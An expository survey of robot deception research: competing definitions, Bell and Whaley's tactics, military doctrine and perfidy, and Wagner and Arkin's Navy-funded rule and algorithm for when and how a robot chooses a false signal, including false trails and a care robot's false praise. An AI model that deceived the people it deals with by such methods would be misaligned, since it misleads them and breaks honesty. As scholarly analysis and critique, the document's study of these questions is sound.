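# Robot deception research and its missing common definition

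## What is robot deception, and what would a theory of it supply?

Robot deception is robot behaviour that leads a person, an animal or another machine to take something false to be true. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers study it. Some want military robots that can mislead an enemy. Others work on robots for homes, schools and hospitals, where a misleading robot may comfort, motivate or wrong people.

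The phrase "robot deception" covers a wide range of cases. A robot at a military base that is about to fall to attackers makes muddy tracks towards one corridor and hides in another. A care robot hears an older person answer a memory question wrongly and makes the happy gesture it normally makes after a right answer. A delivery robot with a broken sensor reports that an open door is shut. Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology built their research around the first case, most fully in *Acting Deceptively* (2011). Shim and Arkin tried the second on people in *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (2016). The third can happen without anyone designing it, since any machine with sensors can go wrong this way.

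The robot that makes the tracks is the deceiver, and the soldier who follows them is the mark. The soldier forms a false belief about where the robot is, and the robot's program selected the tracks because they would produce that belief, which is roughly what intention means in a machine. The older person also forms a false belief, about her own answer, but the designers intended the gesture to benefit her. Anyone who relies on the delivery robot's report also holds a false belief, but one that nobody intended to cause.

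### Deception, lying and error

Most of what robots do to mislead is not lying in the philosophers' sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement that one believes false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it true. A statement needs conventional signs, such as words, semaphore or a nod. Tracks in mud are natural signs, so the hiding robot does not lie. Neither does the householder in Kant's example, who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. The care robot is a less clear case, because although a fake smile is not a statement, a gesture that regularly follows right answers works much like the word "correct". A lie also needs an addressee whom the speaker believes to be a person, and the encyclopedia's examples of addressees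 that do not qualify include goldfish, dogs and robots.

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can deceive without saying anything, or by making a true remark chosen for its misleading implication. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success, so someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has lied but has only tried to deceive.

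Error is harder to distinguish from deception. Under one dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", the delivery robot would be a deceiver. Some philosophers accept that people can deceive by mistake, but many others use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for the rest. The narrower usage suits engineers better, because the wider one would count any miscalibrated thermometer that someone trusts as a deceiver.

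Roboticists and ethicists also disagree about whether deception requires intention, and they often use Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people in therapy, as their example. Sorell and Draper (2017) require "the intentional creation of false beliefs" and find no deception here, because Paro can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) reply that deception can occur without intention. They grant that Paro's makers wanted only a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet, but argue that it still creates an illusion of sentience. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, do not require intention either. They count a designer's use of humanlike features as deception, deliberate or not, once it extends to claimed humanlikeness, agency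 and selfhood.

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (2025), treat deception as intentional but attribute the intention to people rather than the robot. In their view, a robot cannot technically deceive, but it can be an instrument of deception, for which its developers are responsible. They accept that robots often mislead people unintentionally, but their review covers only deliberately programmed behaviour.

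The broken sensor still need not be called deceptive. It misleads until someone repairs it, whereas Paro's fur and movements are part of its design and affect one user after another.

Wagner and Arkin avoided the question of intention by borrowing a definition from Bond and Robinson's 1988 work on the evolution of deception: "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". It covers a grasshopper whose colouring looks like moss and rock, even though nobody intends the deception. It excludes the broken sensor, because the false report does not benefit the robot. Taken literally, it also excludes the care robot that gives praise, because the benefit goes to the person deceived. This is awkward because that robot came from Arkin's own laboratory. By then, Shim and Arkin were following the psychologist Bella DePaulo in sorting deception by motive, as either self-oriented, meant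 to benefit the deceiver, or other-oriented, meant to benefit the one deceived.

### Robots, agents and minds

A robot is a machine with a body, sensors and motors that acts under the control of a program. An autonomous agent is anything, physical or purely software, that chooses its own actions from what it perceives. The literature on robot deception does not consistently distinguish the two, and much of it involves no physical machine. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019), for instance, reports on people who interacted with a mobile robot in a simulator. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies how people and robots deal with each other, tend to care more about the body. Esposito and her co-authors limited their review to robots, leaving out disembodied systems such as large language models, because they hold that embodiment affects both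 how designers build deceptive behaviour and how people perceive it.

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or perceives. Primatologists treat deception as a possible sign of it in monkeys and apes, because an animal that misleads another may have some grasp of what the other thinks. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa make a similar connection for robots in *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015), writing that deception conveys that the robot has a theory of mind for the deceived, which it can use to manipulate their beliefs. In practice, robots have had only a modest version of this ability. Arkin's machines store a partner model, a description of the other agent's possible actions, perceptions and payoffs, which he calls a "simplistic view of theory of mind" in *Robots that Need to Mislead* (2012).

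The target of a robot's deception may also be a machine, which complicates the idea of "false belief". Psychologists broadly agree that deception means fostering or maintaining false belief in the minds of others. According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), computer scientists had to widen that definition to include machines that have no beliefs as such and deception that benefits the deceived. In Wagner and Arkin's laboratory trials, the seeker was a small wheeled robot. It looked at which coloured markers the hider had knocked over, computed the probability of each of three hiding places, and drove to the most probable one. Deceiving it meant making it rate the wrong place as most probable. In much of the technical work, "belief" means only this kind of probability estimate.

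### Definition, taxonomy, theory, measure

A field can run many experiments and still lack a definition of its subject, a taxonomy, a theory or a measure of success. Having one of these does not provide the others, as the muddy tracks example shows.

Which tracks count as deceptive depends on the definition. Wagner and Arkin hold that a robot whose tracks lead to its real hiding place is not deceiving, because the communication is true. But if the soldier expects a trick, true tracks would send him down the wrong corridor. A robot that laid them for that purpose would deceive him under the traditional philosophical definition, which is based on the belief produced and includes true signals. Philosophers call this a double bluff. It is an old and obvious tactic, yet it is deception under only one of the two definitions, so two laboratories using different definitions would be counting different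 things.

A taxonomy sorts the cases that the definition includes. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) summarises Shim and Arkin's 2013 taxonomy, which classifies deception by target (human or non-human), beneficiary (the robot or the target) and means (passive physical traits or active behaviour). In the story of the tracks, the target is a human soldier, the beneficiary is the robot and the means is behaviour. Sorting cases this way can be useful. The seeker in Wagner and Arkin's experiments was always another robot, real or simulated, so their results belong in a different category from the story that motivated them. Whether those results carry over to people is a separate question.

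A theory would predict when deception occurs or when it succeeds. Wagner and Arkin offer part of one. They argue that a robot has reason to deceive when its payoff depends on what the mark does and their interests conflict, and that its deception will work better the more it knows about the mark. The second claim could have turned out false, and it doesn't follow from any definition of deception or classification of cases. It held in their simulations, where the hider escaped in 78 percent of runs when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors and in 95 percent when it knew exactly which sensors the seeker had.

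Those percentages show how often the seeker searched the wrong corridor, which is a crude measure. With three corridors, a seeker that guesses at random goes wrong two times in three, so 78 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The measure also counts lucky escapes as successes. In 20 trials with physical robots, the hider escaped 15 times, but in two of those escapes it had given the wrong signal and the seeker missed it by chance. It would have been more informative to compare the probabilities the seeker computed with those the hider's signal was meant to produce. Wagner and Arkin recognized part of the problem. They did not test their method against a control, because in an area "without established metrics or ground truth" a better score might only reflect a weak control.

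When robots deceive people, whether an experiment counts as a success can depend on the measure chosen. In Shim and Arkin's experiment with 34 older participants, false praise made no significant difference to how many questions they got right, but those who received it reported less frustration. That is a failure if the aim is higher scores, but it may be a success if the aim is for patients to feel better during rehabilitation. Researchers also keep proposing new measures, such as the one for deceptive motion in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*.

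In *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013), Shim and Arkin wrote that "no basic metrics or definitions of robot deception have been proposed yet", a strong claim given that Arkin's laboratory had been working with Bond and Robinson's definition since 2009. They offered a taxonomy in response. Shim's later dissertation, *The benefits of other-oriented robot deception in human-robot interaction*, lists the taxonomy and a computational model as separate contributions, which seems right. As late as 2025, Esposito and her co-authors wrote that scholars do not agree on a definition.

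### A short chronology

Theoretical work on deception by agents began before anyone built a deceptive robot. Wagner (2016), writing on robots that lie, draws on a framework that Vincent and Castelfranchi published in 1979 on the relations between lying, deception and linguistics. In 1987 Yavin published work on pursuit-evasion games "with deception or interrupted observation", in which one player chases another. That line of work is still active. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025) cites both Yavin and a 2021 paper that applies a game-theoretic account of robot deception to pursuit and evasion.

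In 2007, Floreano and colleagues let signalling evolve in colonies of robots, in simulation and on real machines. According to Wagner and Arkin (2009), colonies of genetically similar robots readily evolved cooperative signals. When the robots differed genetically and selection acted on individuals, they evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not.

The US Office of Naval Research funded the next phase of research, in Arkin's laboratory. In 2009 Wagner and Arkin published a rule for when a robot should deceive, and in 2011 they published a method for doing so. The laboratory then simulated squirrels that mislead thieves about their food stores and birds that feign strength, both in 2012. Summing up the work that year, Arkin called the area "still in its infancy" and noted that longer-term deception would need far more sophisticated models of the mark than his one-shot games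 did.

Experiments with people overlapped with the naval work. In 2010 researchers had a robot cheat at rock-paper-scissors, and its opponents became more engaged in the game. Before Shim and Arkin ran their own experiment in 2016, other studies had covered deceptive robot referees, therapy devices that understate how hard a patient is pushing, and robot assistants for children. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) took the subject outside games and clinics with a robot that teases people while handing them a cone-shaped object, as street vendors do with ice cream.

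Ethical argument grew alongside this research. Sharkey and Sharkey were already writing about deception and robots in 2011. In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018), which acknowledges the naval grant, Arkin complained that there were "absolutely no guidelines for researchers in this space". John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, published a guide to the ethics of robotic deception in 2020 that included his own classification.

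In a later review, Esposito and her co-authors searched two databases for papers on robots and deception, found work dated from 1989 to 2024, and kept 16 studies. They excluded deception between robots, which ruled out the hide-and-seek trials. In June 2026, Babel and her co-authors proposed another framework, which covers robots and other AI systems together.

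## What did robotics borrow from military doctrine, biology and psychology?

In 2009, Wagner and Arkin chose Bond and Robinson's definition of deception. They also mentioned definitions from McCleskey, who wrote about special operations, Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, and the economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel. None of the four definitions came from robotics, and each suits the field that produced it.

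### Definitions from biology, economics and psychology

Bond and Robinson wanted to explain how deception evolved. Their 1988 article covers plants, fireflies, octopuses, chimpanzees and people. Plants have no intentions, so a definition that required intention would have excluded part of their subject. They defined deception as a false communication that "tends to benefit the communicator", which allows it to fail quite often, because natural selection works on averages. Bell and Whaley's *Cheating* (1982), which ranges from war to conjuring, cites an estimate by biologists that an advantage of 0.01 percent is enough for a trait to reach half of a species in 5,000 generations. Robots do not reproduce, so an engineer who borrows the definition has to say what counts as a benefit. Wagner and Arkin used the robot's payoff in a game, which the programmer sets.

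Biology also offers a ranking of deception by the abilities it requires. *Evolution and Function of Deception* separates four levels: a misleading body, a fixed pattern of action, learned behaviour and tactical deliberation. Only tactical deliberation implies advanced cognition. Paro's seal-like fur would be a misleading body, and a programmed happy gesture after a wrong answer would be a fixed pattern of action. Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot is harder to classify because it compares the likely effects of different signals, as deliberation requires, but does so with a short calculation over a table of payoffs.

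Wagner and Arkin report that McCleskey defines deception as a deliberate action or series of actions brought about for a specific purpose. The definition doesn't mention falsehood or a target, so it would cover any purposeful act, including repairing a truck. A military reader would assume that the purpose is to mislead an enemy. The definition adds the requirement that deception be deliberate, which Bond and Robinson left out.

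The economists Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, define deception as choosing actions "to induce erroneous inferences so as to take advantage of them". The deceiver's words and actions don't have to be false, as long as the target draws the wrong conclusion and the deceiver benefits from it.

Standard game theory allows for little deception, because in equilibrium players know one another's strategies and discount what they see accordingly. Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, therefore assume that players know their opponents' strategies only coarsely. A player might know how often a certain type of opponent tells the truth overall, but not how that varies with the situation. This knowledge is correct, and the player adopts the simplest theory that fits it. The model formalises what social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error,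 the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and neglect their circumstances. The player therefore takes a run of honest messages as evidence of an honest sender, even if a dishonest one would have sent the same messages while little was at stake.

A later experiment by Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, suggests that people do reason this way. Senders communicated with receivers over several periods, one of which mattered more than the others. About 25 percent of the time, senders told the truth until the key period and then lied, a tactic with a higher expected payoff than the other strategies observed. Most receivers who had not yet met a lie showed no special caution at the key period. The results fit a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely. The true messages prepare the deception, so a researcher who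 counted only false ones would miss most of what the deceiver did. Arkin's one-shot games had no early rounds in which a robot could earn trust this way.

Communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon studied deception in conversation. Their 1996 interpersonal deception theory defines deception as a message that a sender knowingly transmits to foster a false belief or conclusion in the receiver. Their main addition is that the sender and receiver influence each other. The receiver may grow suspicious, the sender may notice and adjust, and the receiver may respond to the adjustment. A robot that deceived people in this sense would have to recognise suspicion as well as produce a misleading signal.

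Shim and Arkin adopted DePaulo's distinction between self-oriented and other-oriented deception, which began as a way to sort lies and does not define them. For example, a guest who praises a bad dinner tells an other-oriented lie.

Results from psychology do not automatically transfer to robots. *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a National Research Council report on human performance, points out that people in laboratory studies lie because an experimenter asks them to, gain nothing from the lie itself and do the target no obvious harm. It also describes a study in which Hopper and Bell had 180 American undergraduates sort 46 words for kinds of deception. The dimension that best separated the words was moral, ranging from harmless and acceptable to harmful and unacceptable. Bond and Robinson's definition does not mention harm, so an engineer who follows it may use "deception" quite differently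 from the people who meet the robot.

### Bell and Whaley's six tactics

Bell and Whaley define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and divide it into two basic forms, hiding the real and showing the false, each with three tactics. They describe each tactic by what it does to a pattern, the set of characteristics by which the mark would recognise something.

*Masking* removes the pattern or blends it into the background. According to *Cheating*, a noisy Soviet submarine once travelled from Murmansk to Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, whose sound covered the submarine's for at least some time. Wagner and Arkin's robot is masked once it is out of sight in its corridor.

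*Repackaging* changes the pattern to match that of something else. In the Korean War, Chinese forces made themselves appear weaker than they were by calling each corps a division and each division a regiment. A reconnaissance drone built to look like a gull would use the same tactic.

*Dazzling* blurs the pattern of something the mark already knows is there. In 1944 General Patton's planners could not hide that his Third Army was moving to relieve Bastogne, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies". *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* contains a close robotic equivalent. Its example is a driver in Paris who has three possible destinations and takes a route that makes some progress towards all of them. The software agent built on this idea chooses moves that keep an observer as uncertain as possible about the agent's goal while still approaching it.

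*Mimicking* copies the characteristics of something real. At Liège in 1914 the Germans assembled about 20,000 men from units of five corps. The Belgians concluded that they faced all five corps, some 150,000 men, and withdrew their infantry screen. In one simulation Arkin describes, a weak bird passes for a strong one by joining a mob that harasses a predator.

*Inventing* creates a new pattern. Examples include rubber tanks and fake airfields. The British also planted a corpse carrying a fictitious officer's papers so that the Germans would learn about it through Spain. A robot would be inventing if it broadcast the radio traffic of an imaginary platoon.

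*Decoying* offers the target an additional, false alternative. For example, a quarterback looks left and then runs right. A squirrel that sees a rival near its food stores starts visiting empty ones, and Arkin's laboratory gave a simulated robot the same behavior.

These tactics overlap. The muddy tracks in Wagner and Arkin's story are inventing because they suggest a journey that never happened, but they are also mimicking because they look like real tracks, and decoying because they point away from the hiding place. Bell and Whaley's own examples overlap too. They classify the false beach that Greek defenders built at Syracuse as inventing, then describe it as mimicking the real one, and they list anglerfish under both tactics.

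Whaley nevertheless claimed that the scheme was complete. According to the National Research Council, he combined the three hiding tactics with the three showing tactics to get nine types of deception, then assigned every entry in an exhaustive list of magic tricks to one of them. It was still unknown in 1991 whether independent judges would classify the tricks the same way. The nine types also require every deception to both hide and show, whereas *Cheating* holds that hiding almost never involves showing. If so, ordinary camouflage doesn't fit any of the nine types.

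A deeper problem is that no counterexample could count against the claim of completeness, because Bell and Whaley write that anything outside the six categories is "not a true deception" but a conceit, such as purple hair. The scheme can still suggest options to a designer looking for ways to mislead, but it gives much less help to a researcher who has to decide whether some behaviour is deceptive at all.

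Dazzling, which Bell and Whaley class as a form of deception, may not create a false belief. The Germans who read orders to five armies may only have been unable to tell which army was real. Bell and Whaley also count military codes as dazzling, because an eavesdropper knows that a message exists but cannot read it. Few people would call encryption deception, and it isn't under the traditional philosophical definition, because nobody forms a false belief. Similarly, when planning researchers reward an agent for making an observer uncertain, the agent may protect a secret well without deceiving anyone in the philosophical sense.

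The National Research Council summarises two kinds of deception that Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig distinguished in 1982. Ambiguity-increasing deception confuses the target, while ambiguity-decreasing deception makes one wrong alternative more attractive. The distinction matters for measuring a robot's success, because the target's uncertainty should rise with the first kind and fall with the second.

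### What military planners add

Military planners use false beliefs to influence what an enemy does. In the 1980s, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's dictionary defined deception as measures that mislead the enemy by manipulating, distorting or falsifying evidence, to make him react in a way that damages his own interests. Feer (2004), in *Thinking About Deception*, still considered the official definition too narrow and recommended thinking about deception simply, in terms of action.

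Brigadier Dudley Clarke, who led British deception planning in Cairo during the Second World War, learned from a failed deception to focus on the enemy's actions, as Major John LeHockey recounts in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989). General Wavell wanted the Italians in Abyssinia to think he would attack from the south, so that they would move troops away from the north. The Italians believed the story, but they pulled back in the south and sent what they could spare to the north, where the British meant to attack. Afterwards, Clarke's staff always asked a general what he wanted the enemy to do, not what he wanted it to think.

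Clarke's first plan was a successful deception by the philosopher's standard (belief) but worse than doing nothing by the planner's (action). Robot experiments use both standards without always distinguishing them, though a robot could do well on one and badly on the other. Wagner and Arkin recorded where the seeker went, which is an action. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, 69 people estimated how likely each destination was, which measures belief.

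The US Army published a field manual on deception, FM 90-2, *Battlefield Deception*, in 1988, and Arkin cites it as a sign that deceptive robots could be valuable in war. The Army published a later manual, FM 3-13.4, in February 2019. According to ClearanceJobs' *Military Deception Much More Than the Fog of War* (2019), it covers how to plan, coordinate, execute and assess deception, and is based on the view that techniques change while the principles stay constant.

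American doctrine sums up those principles as "see, think, do", and planners work through the three steps in reverse. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies wanted Germany to keep forces away from Normandy. Hitler therefore had to think that the invasion would come at Calais, and for that, German intelligence had to see the radio traffic and dummy equipment of an army group that did not exist.

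LeHockey gives a longer sequence. The planner decides what his side wants to achieve, how he wants the enemy to react, and which person on the enemy side makes the relevant decision. He then works out a false picture that is credible, simple, consistent and can be confirmed by several sources. Next he chooses what to hide and what to show, and finds channels that the enemy monitors, because dummy radio messages are useless if the enemy can't hear them. Finally he looks for feedback to learn whether the plan is working, a step missing from a robot that sends a single signal and then waits.

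Some of this advice would be hard to program. LeHockey wants the planner to know what the enemy believes, wishes to believe and is prepared to believe. American doctrine similarly teaches that reinforcing an existing belief is easier than creating a new one. A partner model that lists only actions, perceptions and payoffs has no information about these beliefs.

Advice about the enemy's sensors is less settled. Under a doctrinal rule named after the British scientist R. V. Jones, a target with more sources of information is harder to deceive. LeHockey argues that more surveillance may also give the deceiver more channels for false evidence. Both can be right, depending on how many channels the deceiver controls. A robot that leaves tracks on the floor to mislead a seeker controls one channel, but a seeker with a heat camera has another.

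Scott Gerwehr and Russell Glenn, who studied deception in urban warfare at the RAND Corporation, graded deceptions by how much each responds to circumstances. A static deception stays in place whatever happens, a dynamic one switches on under set conditions, and an adaptive one changes with the situation. They called a deception premeditative if the planner designs it from knowledge of the target's sensors and search habits. Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot has a little of that knowledge, but it does not revise its signal once the seeker has set off.

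Doctrine also names particular manoeuvres, and The Lightning Press' *Military Deception* quotes the joint definitions. A feint is an offensive action that involves contact with the adversary and misleads him about the time or place of the main attack. A demonstration is a show of force without contact. A ruse is a trick of war, usually one that deliberately exposes false information to the adversary's intelligence collection.

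### Ruses and perfidy

Lawyers use "ruse" more widely, for any permitted act meant to mislead an adversary, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations or false information. Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to rely on a protection that the law of war grants, intending to betray that trust. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by raising a white flag to bring the enemy into the open and then firing on them.

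Bell and Whaley's categories do not determine whether a deception is lawful. Hiding a tank under a canvas truck body and disguising an armed robot as an ambulance are both repackaging, but the first is lawful, while using the disguised robot to attack and kill would be perfidy. A robot could probably play dead lawfully, because the law protects wounded soldiers and not broken machines. It would be unlawful, however, for a robot to send its operators' offer of surrender and then open fire.

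A program that scores signals only by their effect on the mark cannot distinguish these cases. The white flag might even score best, because soldiers have good reason to trust it. Designers would have to exclude such signals before the program began its search.

### Deceiving with a machine and deception by a machine

In 2025 Russian forces were flying Gerbera drones, made cheaply of foam and plywood, among their Shahed attack drones so that Ukrainian air defences would waste ammunition on them. Bell and Whaley would call this mimicking. The Gerbera is an unmanned aircraft that misleads people, but in this role it does not select a misleading signal, because people chose its shape, route and place in the attack.

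The US Army has tested equipment that reproduces the radio and digital signatures of its units. One system, tested in 2024, would record the electronic profile of a command post and broadcast it from another location. Even with this much automation, an officer still decides that the enemy should see a command post there.

One way to distinguish deceiving with a machine from deception by a machine is to ask whether the machine would act differently if the party being deceived were different. A decoy drone on a preset route would fly the same way even if air defences ignored it. Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot would choose another signal if its partner model described a seeker with different sensors. The robot selects the signal for its expected effect, and to that extent the deception is its own. This does not settle who is responsible, and Esposito and her co-authors would call even the hiding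 robot an instrument of its developers.

Bond and Robinson's definition, in which deception benefits the communicator, is hard to apply to decoys. A decoy drone that works gets shot at, so the drone itself gains nothing. The definition fits only if the communicator is the army that launched it. Biologists rarely have this problem with moths, whose disguise protects their own bodies. Engineers who borrow the definition have to decide whether "the communicator" means the machine, its operator or its manufacturer.

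### Four cases

The table applies each definition to four cases: sand-coloured paint on a ground robot in a desert, the muddy tracks, a care robot's false praise and the delivery robot's broken sensor. The praise here is spoken, and its only purpose is to encourage the patient.

| Definition | Camouflage | False trail | White lie that helps the mark | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Robinson: false communication that tends to benefit the communicator | Yes; no intention needed | Yes | No, unless the communicator also gains | No, unless the error regularly pays |
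| McCleskey: deliberate action for a specific purpose | Yes; someone chose the paint | Yes | Yes | No; not deliberate |
| Ettinger and Jehiel: actions chosen to exploit wrong inferences | Yes, if chosen so that the enemy infers nothing is there | Yes | Doubtful; nobody exploits the patient | No; nobody chose it to mislead |
| Buller and Burgoon: message knowingly sent to foster a false belief | Doubtful; paint is hardly a message | Yes, if tracks count as a message | Yes | No; not sent knowingly |
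| DePaulo: self-oriented and other-oriented lies | Not covered; not a lie | Self-oriented, if it counts as a lie | Yes; other-oriented | No; not a lie |
| Bell and Whaley: advantageous distortion of perceived reality | Yes; masking | Yes; showing the false | Only if the deceiver gains | No; no advantage |
| US military doctrine: misleading a decision-maker into a harmful action | Not by itself | Yes, if planned to produce a particular action | No; the patient is not an adversary | No; no plan |

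There is little dispute that a false trail is deception, which may explain why it was a convenient first example for roboticists. Definitions differ more on camouflage. American military doctrine treats the routine camouflage of vehicles as a deceptive activity but reserves the word "deception" for a deliberate effort to make an enemy decision-maker act. The same paint would count as deception if it were part of a plan to make a commander send his reserves elsewhere.

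Whether Bond and Robinson's definition covers the white lie depends on how broadly one reads "benefit". If encouragement keeps the patient using the robot, the robot's manufacturer gains, and the definition might apply. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* gives Bell and Whaley's definition as "the distortion of perceived reality", without the word "advantageous". Omitting that word makes the definition include the white lie whether or not anyone gains, and the definition no longer clearly excludes the broken sensor.

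Definitions of deception also differ on honest error. Suppose a robot's battery gauge reads too low, so staff always charge that robot first. The report is false and regularly benefits the robot, so Bond and Robinson's definition would include it, although nobody meant to mislead anyone. Whaley separated such cases from deception by calling unintentional misleading "misrepresentation". The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose scheme the National Research Council also describes, classified deception as intended or unintended, so for them an error could be a kind of deception.

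## How did a Navy-funded robot decide when and how to deceive?

The muddy tracks come from a scenario that Wagner and Arkin used in both their 2009 and 2011 papers. Attackers are overrunning a base, and if they find the robot, they gain its hardware and information. The robot has to recognise that the situation calls for deception, choose a hiding place and make the attackers search elsewhere. The 2009 paper covers the first task, and the 2011 paper covers all three.

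Wagner and Arkin accept that some robots, such as those on covert operations, might deceive constantly and that many others should never deceive. They were interested in a robot that deceives occasionally, so it needs a test for when to do it.

### When a situation warrants deception

The test starts from an outcome matrix, a table of two agents' payoffs for every pair of actions they may choose. The analysis comes from interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed to describe dealings between people. In this theory, interdependence measures how much an agent's payoff depends on what the other agent does, from 0 to 1. Correspondence measures how much the two agents' interests agree, from -1 (complete conflict) to 1 (complete agreement).

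Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, explained how a robot could calculate both. In their example, one robot cleans up a toxic spill while a person steers another robot to rescue the victims. If the two jobs are separate, neither robot's payoff depends on what the other does. But if the victims need cleaning before anyone can move them, each robot succeeds only when both choose the same task.

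When each agent has two possible actions, the calculation needs three numbers per agent:

- Own control (O) is the change in the agent's average payoff when it switches its own action.
- Partner control (P) is the change when the other agent switches.
- Joint control (J) is the average payoff when the two actions match minus the average when they differ.

For one agent, interdependence is then

(P² + J²) / (O² + P² + J²)

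and correspondence, which takes in both agents, is

2(O₁P₂ + P₁O₂ + J₁J₂) / (O₁² + P₁² + J₁² + O₂² + P₂² + J₂²).

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two agents gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 12 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent averages 4 by cooperating and 8 by defecting, so O is -4. It averages 10 when its partner cooperates and 2 when its partner defects, so P is 8. It averages 6 whether the two agents' actions match or differ, so J is 0. Interdependence is 64/80, or 0.8, which means each agent depends heavily on the other. Correspondence is -128/160, or -0.8, which means their interests mostly conflict.

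Wagner and Arkin's 2011 rule says that a situation warrants deception when interdependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below -0.33. They derive these conditions from two parts of Bond and Robinson's definition of deception, benefit and falsehood. A deceiver whose payoff does not depend on the mark gains nothing by misleading it. If their interests agree, a true message should serve the deceiver just as well.

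The second argument is weaker than the first. Wagner and Arkin suggest that a rescue robot might deceive a panicking victim to calm them or get them to cooperate. But both parties want the rescue to succeed, and a matrix built on that shared goal would have high correspondence, so the rule would not allow deception. Wagner and Arkin reply, correctly, that a helper's goals sometimes conflict with a patient's, but the rule accounts for such a conflict only if someone has written it into the payoffs.

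The thresholds are "application specific" constants, so the designer chooses them. In 2009 the threshold for interdependence was 0.66. Even when both conditions hold, the robot still needs a signal that can mislead this particular mark.

### Five games, one wrong sentence and a missing minus sign

Wagner and Arkin tried the rule on five standard games to see whether it identifies the situations in which people deceive. The table lists one agent's payoffs in this order: both cooperate, it alone cooperates, it alone defects, neither cooperates. The last column shows the result of applying the thresholds of 0.49 and -0.33 to the published coordinates.

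| Situation | Payoffs | Interdependence | Correspondence | Published verdict | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12, 6, 6, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | No |
| Competitive | 6, 0, 12, 6 | 0.5 | -1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Trust | 12, 0, 8, 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8, 0, 12, 4 | 0.8 | -0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | 8, 4, 12, 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No | No |

The 2008 formulas reproduce all ten coordinates, but the discussion of them contains a mistake. Wagner and Arkin write that the cooperative situation fails the test partly because its interdependence is below 0.49, when it is 0.5. The situation still fails, because its correspondence of 1.0 is enough to rule deception out. The mistake probably comes from a change of threshold. Under the 2009 threshold of 0.66, the sentence about the cooperative situation was true, but the table showed the competitive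 situation passing when its interdependence, also 0.5, was too low. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 made the table correct but the sentence false.

Trust and chicken have different verdicts, but the formulas give them identical coordinates. In both games own control is 0 and partner control is 8. Joint control is 4 in trust, where matching actions give higher payoffs on average, and -4 in chicken, where differing actions do. The formulas only square joint control or multiply one agent's by the other's, which removes the minus sign that distinguishes the two games.

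With these payoffs, the rule does not recommend deception in chicken. Wagner and Arkin treat chicken as a borderline case because, they say, the answer depends on how much more the risky action can win than the safe one. They are right about chicken games in general. If the payoff for giving way falls from 4 to 1 and the payoff for successful daring rises from 12 to 16, correspondence drops to about -0.37 and the rule recommends deception. But the answer for trust games also depends on the payoffs, so either both games should count as borderline or neither should. If a lone defector gets 11 instead of 8, and mutual defection yields 8 instead of 4, the game still fits the description of trust, but its correspondence is about -0.36.

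Wagner and Arkin's everyday examples are more persuasive than the coordinates. They illustrate chicken with negotiating to buy a home, where people often bluff, and trust with lending money to a friend. That contrast comes from knowing how people behave, and the coordinates do not capture it. Wagner and Arkin call the table preliminary evidence and say that only psychological experiments could confirm that it matches what people do. The table gives little support even for a preliminary claim, because it has only four fairly clear cases and a fifth whose verdict the rule does not produce.

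### From the true matrix to a false signal

Once the rule calls for deception, the robot has to choose a false signal. Wagner and Arkin distinguish the true outcome matrix, which holds the actual payoffs given what the deceiver intends to do, from the induced matrix, which holds the payoffs the deceiver wants the mark to believe.

Suppose there are two corridors and the robot has decided to hide in the left one. In the true matrix, the soldier gets 10 for searching left, where he would find the robot, and -10 for searching right, where he would miss it. The program finds the soldier's action that would hurt the robot most, which is searching left, and subtracts a constant of 20 from its value. It then adds 20 to the value of searching right. In the induced matrix, searching left is worth -10 and searching right is worth 10, so a soldier who believed these values would go right.

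The numbers are arbitrary, but their size matters. With constants of 10, both searches would be worth 0, so the soldier would have no reason to prefer either. If the constants are very large, the robot may have no signal strong enough to make anyone believe the resulting matrix.

The program goes through a list of possible signals. In the three-corridor version, the robot can fake a heat signature, a sound or a set of tracks on the left, centre or right. The program predicts how each signal would change the mark's view of the payoffs, then looks for the one whose predicted matrix is closest to the induced matrix.

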